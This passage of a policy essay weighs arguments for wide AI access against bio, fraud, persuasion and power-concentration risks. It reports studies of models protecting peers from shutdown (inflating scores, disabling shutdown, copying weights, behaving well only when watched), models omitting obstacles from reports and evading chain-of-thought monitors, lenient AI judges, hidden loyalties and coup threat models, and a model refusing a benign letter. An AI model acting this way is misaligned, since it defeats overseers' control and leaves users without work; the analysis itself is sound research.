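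Some governments are also trying to give defenders better AI. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the UK, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

### How much AI helps a beginner

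Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other existing tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of uplift. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted, without instruction, a set of tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. Seventy-six of them worked with the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

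Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who did not have AI (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval is very wide. It runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the result is compatible with AI being a hindrance or a considerable help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

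The people with AI did somewhat better on partial measures. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact and estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

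Tests on a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, think the trial's result is only partly explained by the manual skill and judgement that laboratory work takes and that people don't learn from text. They went back to the trial's conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. By the original count, 56 of the AI users had asked for the right materials for one task and only 12 had completed it, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But only 29 had used a combination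 and method that could have worked. That puts the completion rate at 41% (12 of 29), roughly double the 21% (12 of 56) from the original count.

The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Nobody seems to have published one yet. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

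Specialists disagree about what to conclude in the meantime. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people who work on biosecurity count too heavily on attackers lacking laboratory experience. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of chatbots on present biological risk fairly limited, according to *New York Times*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of that newspaper's reporting. The article warns, however, that models built specifically for biological research could change this.

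### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that a small laboratory experiment Anthropic ran in 2024 found no sign that Claude improved people's performance. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored higher and made fewer important errors than those with only the internet. Writing a plan is much easier than obtaining a weapon, but Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help people with a basic scientific education, and it added stronger protections.

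The company now sorts models by two thresholds. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that a model would reach it by replacing the very specialised expertise a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

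Anthropic treated most of its leading models of 2026 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that none had reached CB-2. But *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calls the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The Opus 5 card again reports CB-1 but not CB-2, and Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. Anthropic thinks the weaker Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, though it is uncertain about this.

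These judgements don't necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, in which beginners gained little. They concern newer models, and a company may treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities because it suspects them, without having proved them. Anthropic also assesses its own products. MCNAIR's outside review of Mythos 5.1 could use only public evidence, and the newest automated CB-2 test it found was from May.

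Anthropic says that this year it stopped several scientists who were using its models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. If they had been using an equally capable open-weight model, no company could have stopped them.

### Zuckerberg's exception for biology

In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than cybersecurity. He says there are few precedents for judging the risk. For decades, people have been able to make harmful compounds but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than cyberattacks. He wants labs to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models. He also wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to control the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. If harmful cases begin to appear,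 he would adjust the strategy.

Past attacks have been few and mostly small. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 Americans and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. In response, 32,000 people were put on preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million. Anthrax doesn't spread readily from person to person, which limited the damage.

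How reassuring this history is depends on why attacks have been rare. AI changes little by making attacks easier if few people want to carry one out, as Zuckerberg suggests, but it could change a great deal if some people have wanted to and lacked the skill. It is hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because people who give up for lack of skill leave little trace. Zuckerberg's plan to wait for harmful cases is reasonable only if the early ones are small, and by the time they appear it may be too late to withdraw an open-weight model.

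His exception also weakens the general argument. Elsewhere in the essay he warns that restricting capabilities leads to centralisation and a lack of checks and balances. Yet reducing a model's biological risks means restricting what its users can do with it, and someone at the lab has to set the limit. Zuckerberg could fairly answer that free societies ban nerve gas while letting people own knives, and that an exception for the worst weapons doesn't threaten the rule. But then wide access has to be justified separately for each capability, by asking how quickly defenders can respond, and critics can ask the same question about tools for cyberattacks.

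His other argument, that defenders will have more computing power, also works less well here. Hindustan Times notes that fairly small models trained on biological data can design new viruses. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported 16 working viruses that infect bacteria and could lead to new treatments. A government with a thousand times an attacker's computing power would still have to test its vaccine on people.

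### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Controlling materials, as Zuckerberg recommends, is most practical where many users depend on a few suppliers. Biologists commonly order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. The company doesn't need a better AI model than the attacker has, because a design is harmless until someone makes it, and the company can refuse to make it.

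Progress in AI can weaken screening. In October 2025 researchers showed in computer tests that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the screening software. They didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and the companies shipped fixes before the study came out. This is like patching software, with the advantage that a few companies can update their systems on behalf of everyone else, though somebody has to keep paying for the updates.

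On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that gives screening some legal force. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by NIST, a government standards agency. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that make DNA must not run a job unless verified software has approved it. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding. The full rules take effect in October 2027.

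The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Congress is considering bills to close this gap. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

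An attacker needs only one DNA supplier that fails to catch a dangerous order. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order, and attackers who could identify the other 28% could order from them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through. An attacker who has to guess risks being reported to the authorities on the first attempt, so screening can deter attackers even if it wouldn't always catch them.

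### AI against expert persuaders

Screening has no obvious equivalent in persuasion, because anyone with an internet connection can start a conversation. AI is already better at persuasion than people who do it for a living, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a written conversation with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

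| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. No debater beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

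The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed minds more, even when some of the claims were false. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

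In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by almost 7p and the AI by 21p.

Each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader, whereas Zuckerberg's courtroom example has two superintelligent lawyers arguing before a judge who hears both. If rival campaigns have equally persuasive AI, they may cancel each other out among voters who talk to both. But a fraud victim hears only from the fraudster. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access among users could still leave power with the companies that supply the models, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. On the other hand, cheap persuasion could help small charities and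 activist groups compete with richer rivals.

The results probably overstate what happens outside an experiment. Participants were paid, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, much longer than most people would give a stranger's message. The effects also faded. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no measurable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

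### Stopping scams and fakes

Unlike defenders against disease, defenders against fraud can stop many attacks before anyone sees them. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, deceptive messages and malware. An email provider sees the same trick aimed at thousands of people and can protect all of them with one change to its filter. AI makes this harder by letting fraudsters write a different message for each victim, so the filter has to recognise a message's purpose as well as its wording.

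Automatic detection of fake images, video and audio has been less reliable. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a benchmark made up of fakes that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, leading open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on it than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have both changed since then, but detectors face a lasting difficulty because a forger can test a fake against any publicly available detector before releasing it.

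False claims may be easier for AI to refute than to defend convincingly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers preliminary evidence of this from AI debates. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories. But a refutation helps only if the person hears it, and someone in the middle of a scam may not ask a second AI. Labeling AI-written messages is also unlikely to be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that telling people that AI wrote a message hasn't made it less persuasive.

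The most dependable defences against fraud may therefore be those that work even if the victim believes the story. A bank can delay an unusual transfer for a day, and a company can require an employee to confirm a payment by calling a number it already has. Like DNA screening, these measures control a step that must happen before words can cause harm. They don't require the defender to have better AI than the attacker, but they do inconvenience honest customers.

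Some fraud will still succeed, but a bank can refund the customer and use the report to catch the next attempt, and a scam that empties one account doesn't spread to others. A contagious disease released in an attack would pass from person to person, the deaths it caused couldn't be undone, and defenders might learn what they had missed only after the worst of the harm. Such an attack is close to what Bostrom describes in his vulnerable world hypothesis, and stopping nearly every attempt wouldn't be enough.

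Political persuasion is harder to classify. Most changes of opinion are small and reversible, and opponents have time to respond. But an election happens on a particular day, and its winner may govern for years. Most of the AI's effect in the experiments faded within months, so a campaign that reached undecided voters in the final week would have much more influence than one that reached them months earlier. It would also leave opponents only a few days to respond.

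## AI systems that check other AI systems

A bank that uses AI to stop fraud relies on that AI to work for the bank. LeCun and Zuckerberg likewise rely on the defenders' AI to work for the defenders, because both expect AI systems to do much of the work of restraining other AI systems. If the defenders' AI serves some other goal, giving them more of it won't make them safer.

### Police, and agents with competing aims

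LeCun compares good AI with the police. An individual officer is often no stronger than a criminal. Police forces work because officers can call for help, have legal powers that criminals lack, and can lose their jobs if they side with criminals. Owning a capable AI system doesn't provide any of this by itself.

Zuckerberg relies more on competition. In the Meta essay, agents that serve different users, and labs with different values, check one another as competitors do in an economy. The agents don't have to be virtuous, since a bank's agent resists a fraudster's agent because the bank would otherwise lose money.

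This asks less of AI than LeCun's comparison does, but four things still have to be true:

- Each agent serves its own user.
- Agents notice when other agents do harm.
- The agents don't all make the same mistakes.
- An agent that notices harm can lawfully do something about it.

### Do agents serve their users?

LeCun doesn't expect AI systems to turn on their owners. He told Perrigo that the desire to dominate isn't correlated with intelligence. In his view, humans evolved that desire because they live in hierarchical groups, while orangutans, which he says are not social animals, have no use for it. He also argues that people set an AI system's goals, and that nobody would buy one whose goal was domination.

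*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is evidence that models can also pursue goals nobody set. Researchers from two University of California campuses gave eight leading models tasks that would lead to another AI model being shut down. All eight sometimes protected the other model, though nobody asked them to or rewarded them for it. Between them, they inflated the other model's scores, disabled the shutdown, copied the model to another server, or behaved well only when they seemed to be being watched.

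*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown in up to 95% of trials when it had a good history with the other model. Gemini 3 Flash tampered with its own shutdown in 2.3% of trials when it was alone and in nearly all trials when another model was present. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task as unethical. Dietrich points out that an open refusal at least lets the user reconsider the instruction, although the model is still overriding it.

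The highest rates come from artificial scenarios under the conditions that most encouraged the behaviour, and developers have since released newer models. The researchers don't claim that the models have feelings. One possible explanation, according to Fortune (2026), is that models imitate how people in their training data protect one another. The rates were much lower when the two models had a history of conflict, which is somewhat encouraging for Zuckerberg, who wants agents to be rivals.

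Zuckerberg expects users to keep AI agents loyal by rejecting the ones they don't trust. His example of a disloyal AI is a model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardised testing unethical. Users notice a refusal immediately, and billions of them would find many other faults, but they may never notice what an agent leaves out. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models it released in November 2026 were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

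Even perfect loyalty protects only the agent's own user. A fraudster's loyal agent won't report him, so somebody else's agent has to catch him.

### Can one model catch another?

AI can notice some attacks, since an AI system raised the first alarm at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's agents cooperated in that attack although they were supposed to work separately, and none of them alerted a human.

METR has tested whether one model can detect when an agent is secretly pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) shows that the monitoring model's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent. If weaker monitors do worse, as seems likely, a clinic with a free AI agent could miss an attack by someone using a frontier model.

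Models can also be lenient towards work that resembles their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes a test in which models rated software patches and other actions from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk. The researchers either left the work unattributed or presented it as the model's own earlier work. In some trials they changed only that label, so any change in the rating had to come from it. The models rated work more leniently when it was presented as their own. If the bank and the fraudster use the same model, the bank's agent may be too lenient towards the fraudster's.

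Dietrich's remedy is to remove model names before one AI system judges another, and to keep the names in a log that people can inspect. This would take very little effort. But he hasn't tested it in his own system, which uses several models to rate political statements, and he accepts that a judge might still recognise a model from its writing.

### Many agents, few models

Suppose a bank has five AI agents inspect every payment, and each misses one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss only one fraud in 100,000. If all five run on the same model, they may miss the same one in ten. If they share a weakness that only 2% of frauds exploit, at least that 2% will get through no matter how many agents the bank adds. A clever fraudster will look for such a weakness, and can do so in private if the agents run on an open-weight model.

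Most people's agents will probably be built on a handful of models, so Zuckerberg's billions of agents could share a few sets of weaknesses. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests the models make similar errors because they learn from much of the same text, receive similar training from human feedback and have similar designs.

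That correlation probably makes the problem look worse than it is. If two people put the chance of every event at around 50%, both estimates would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Their errors would be strongly correlated even if they had never met or read the same newspaper.

Multiple-choice questions are a better test because a model can be wrong in several ways. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, two models that both get it wrong will choose the same one a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answers more often than chance. It concludes that a different maker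 or design is only weak evidence that two models will fail independently.

*Great Models Think Alike* found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that the difficulty of the questions explains little of this. If that continues, AI checkers will become less independent of the systems they check, just as AI mistakes become harder for people to spot.

These studies mostly measure mistakes about facts, so they don't show that models from different labs would tolerate the same crimes. Zuckerberg could be right that labs with different values would catch things that others let through. But a bank that wants five independent checks should test whether its agents fail on the same cases, and at least one check should not rely on AI, such as a delay on large transfers.

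### What a careful defender would refuse to do

An agent that finds the server behind a fraud can block its messages, warn the bank and report it to the hosting company. But it generally can't break into the server and delete the program without committing a crime. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* applies this point to AI powerful enough to take over the world. Such a system has to stay within the law if it follows its owners' intentions and they are liable for what it does. LeCun's good AI may therefore not be allowed to stop the bad AI. Governments can give the police wider powers, but the defence would depend on how quickly the police act, no matter how many people own capable agents.

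Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, takes up the most dangerous version of this problem in a 2022 essay, "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?" AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. In the case that worries him, a careful developer already has an AGI under control when somebody else builds one that isn't. His argument runs roughly as follows:

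1. An out-of-control AGI may need only one successful route to catastrophe, such as an engineered disease or a false alarm that starts a nuclear war. The defender has to protect all of them.
2. Many of the systems that need protection belong to other people. An army won't quickly give somebody else's AI full access to its computers, even if the AI needs that access to secure them.
3. The surest defence may be to stop the dangerous AGI from being built at all. Detecting every attempt could mean breaking into data centres all over the world, including secret military ones.
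4. A cautious developer would refuse to do that. It might use its AGI for cancer research instead, while a reckless developer finished building the dangerous one.
5. Over time, more groups will be able to build an AGI. Even if the first eleven accept advice on safety, the twelfth may not.

The fourth step is the hardest for LeCun to answer. A developer cautious enough to keep its AGI under control is less likely to let the AGI do what would stop a reckless rival. Seth Herd recommends Byrnes's essay for its discussion of nuclear weapons, which Herd considers the biggest risk. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* he worries that more and more people will have obedient AI that can improve itself. He hopes governments will agree to stop others from building AGI, share the benefits widely, and use their own AGI to enforce the agreement with as little force as possible.

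The best reply to Byrnes is that a long enough lead could make drastic measures unnecessary. With a year's head start, an aligned AGI might legally build far better defences against disease and cyberattack, and its developer could give rivals a safe design that saved them work. That may well be right, but the safety would then come from being ahead, and wide sharing makes it harder for a careful developer to stay ahead.

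Another reply is that the first AI systems to go out of control may be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. Such an early failure would warn people and could persuade governments to authorise defences that now look extreme. Byrnes's argument is also weaker for less severe harms, because one country can protect much of its population without help from every other country. Few methods of attack could kill nearly everyone.

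Some people conclude from such arguments that one team with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. *Pivotal act intentions* argues that this reasoning is flawed and that it harms an institution to adopt such a plan. These objections don't show that defence would be easy without the plan. Byrnes himself is more confident that people need to find out whether such a step is necessary than that anyone should take it.

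### How a short lead could become decisive

The checks that agents provide also depend on nobody being too far ahead. The main threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version faster. Zuckerberg acknowledges the danger more openly than most advocates of sharing, warning that a system "running on a fraction of the world's compute" could "become the singular superintelligence we fear".

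Suppose a lab takes 12 months to develop one generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. A second lab follows the same path but starts three months later.

| Months since the leader started | Generations the leader has finished | Generations the follower has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 23.25 | 5 | 2 |
| 23.6 | 6 | 2 |

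The follower is always three months behind, but as generations get shorter, that gap grows from a quarter of a generation to four generations. If every generation took 12 months, the follower would never be more than one generation behind. Real progress can't keep accelerating like this forever, because experiments take time and labs can't build chips instantly, but it's unclear how long it would accelerate before these limits slowed it down.

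### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Human researchers remain in control and use the models mostly as assistants.

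Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. He cautions that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the harder parts of research.

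Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimate may be too high, but it is compatible with a much smaller effect on the company's overall pace. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the work would go 2.2 times as fast. On these numbers, speeding up further would depend mainly on AI taking over the other 45%.

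Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to the redactions, METR's close ties to the industry and the timing, since Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. That doesn't fit the idea that the company was simply exaggerating for investors, although a company has more reason to play down acceleration in a report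 about risks.

Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which is roughly double the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already met it. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the investigation behind its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

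Sceptics doubt that the acceleration will compound. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, argues that using AI to improve AI is a long-standing practice and differs from handing AI control of the research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the published research and finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones. But the research doesn't yet establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

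The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open-weight model edited its own weights and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

The evidence therefore suggests that at least one company has a loop that still includes people. It doesn't yet show whether the loop is self-reinforcing, because a one-time doubling of the pace would so far look much the same as the first year of a continuing acceleration.

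### Zuckerberg's two remedies

Zuckerberg's simplest remedy is for several labs to reach self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems can check one another. He doesn't put much weight on it, because he sees no clear reason to expect those systems to be benevolent. The labs would also have to reach that point very close together. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival and progressed at 1.9 times the old pace while the rival stayed at the old pace, its lead after a year would equal almost 14 months of progress at that old pace. Rivals are probably speeding up too. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

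Outsiders can't easily tell how close the labs are. The Indian Express reports that between July and October Anthropic finished training three models that it hadn't released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the case for acceleration is weaker when based only on public models. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly on the grounds that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but keeping the methods secret also makes it less likely that the labs will reach the same capabilities at about the same time.

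The other remedy is for people to direct the large majority of compute towards their own goals. How much that helps depends on whether everyone gets the improvements. Suppose that a self-improving system runs on a share s of the world's compute and gets m times as much intelligence from each chip as everyone else does. It has more effective compute than everyone else combined when

m × s > 1 − s

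With 10% of the world's compute, the system needs to get more than nine times as much intelligence from each chip as everyone else does to exceed their total. With 20%, it needs more than four times as much. Reserving 80% for people therefore protects them only against gains of up to four times, if the system's owner keeps the gains private. If everyone gets the same improvement, people's 80% of the chips gives them 80% of the intelligence again.

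Spreading improvements quickly may therefore matter more than exactly how compute is divided. Zuckerberg thinks that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, which would help. But he also calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", so each lab has a reason to keep an improvement to itself for at least that long. In the example of the two labs, the leader produced its fourth generation in only six weeks, which is less than two months.

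## What concentrated control of AI puts at risk

A lab that keeps its best improvements to itself gains an advantage over other labs. Many people favour wide access because they worry about what such a lab, or a government, could then do to everyone else. Rulers and companies have always needed many people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse, quit or vote. Advanced AI could make many of these people unnecessary.

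### Seizing power with few helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI more capable than people at most kinds of work would let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy, and that this could happen suddenly.

One way is for a president or general to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. A coup today needs thousands of people to go along with it. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament and the attempt collapsed within days. A plot is also easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of exposing it, a plot involving 100 people stays secret about 13% of the time, and one involving five people about 90%.

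*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that someone who isn't officially in command could take control of an automated army through a cyberattack, a backdoor (a hidden way around a system's security) or instructions that an insider had planted.

Davidson and his co-authors emphasize the risk of hidden loyalties. The people who build an AI system could secretly train it to serve them. It would behave normally in tests, and perhaps for years after an army bought it, and then follow its builders' orders at the decisive moment. Testing can't rule this out, because nobody can try every situation where the loyalty might appear. If the system helped to design its successor, it could pass the loyalty on. Copies of one model might run most of an army, which is more than a disloyal general commands.

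Insiders could also use a powerful model before anyone else has one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines a company executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the company's next AI system. If nobody oversees them, they could use it for their own purposes and eventually against an elected government. They could ask the model for help with strategy, propaganda or hacking, so they might not need robots or an automated army. Exclusive access is therefore the danger most likely to arrive first. Companies already have unreleased models, including the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but nobody has shown that any existing model could help a few people overthrow a government.

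These arguments are about AI that doesn't exist yet. Today's armies need people to fuel, arm and repair their machines, and legislatures can refuse to automate them. But a country may feel it has to automate if its rivals do.

### When states and firms stop needing people

People could also lose power without anybody plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they can't function without people. About 60% of US national output goes to labour and about 70% of it is consumer spending, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for one another. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has historically encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights.

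If AI does most of the work, money will no longer go mainly to workers, and governments will collect more of their taxes from AI companies. A government with automated police will worry less about officers who might refuse an order. It may also be able to predict and prevent protests, which would take away the public's last resort.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people may be richer than today and still hold elections, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and a shrinking share of the economy responds to what people want. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to afford necessities in a country that looks wealthy in economic statistics.

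In a related argument, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare AI with oil in The Intelligence Curse. A government has a financial reason to educate its people when it depends on taxing their work, but not when it lives on oil revenue, and citizens of resource-rich states often do badly. They expect AI revenue to have the same effect on governments and companies. They answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that somebody still has to pay for the school, and those with the money would get no return from it.

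Oil states have a more mixed record than the word "curse" suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea received similar resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, think the threat of revolt led rulers like Oman's to share the money. Drago and Laine don't expect that threat to protect people from a regime with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early.

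Norway is a better precedent. It was a stable democracy with a capable, fairly honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A country with working elections and courts therefore has some reason for optimism if it taxes AI companies while voters can still insist on it.

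The comparison with oil is imperfect. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. But if several companies sell similar AI, competition may lower prices and pass much of the gain to buyers. Both arguments also assume that AI replaces nearly all human work. If people do a fifth of the valuable work, employers and tax collectors still need them.

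Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approached the oil shares, governments would depend much less on their citizens.

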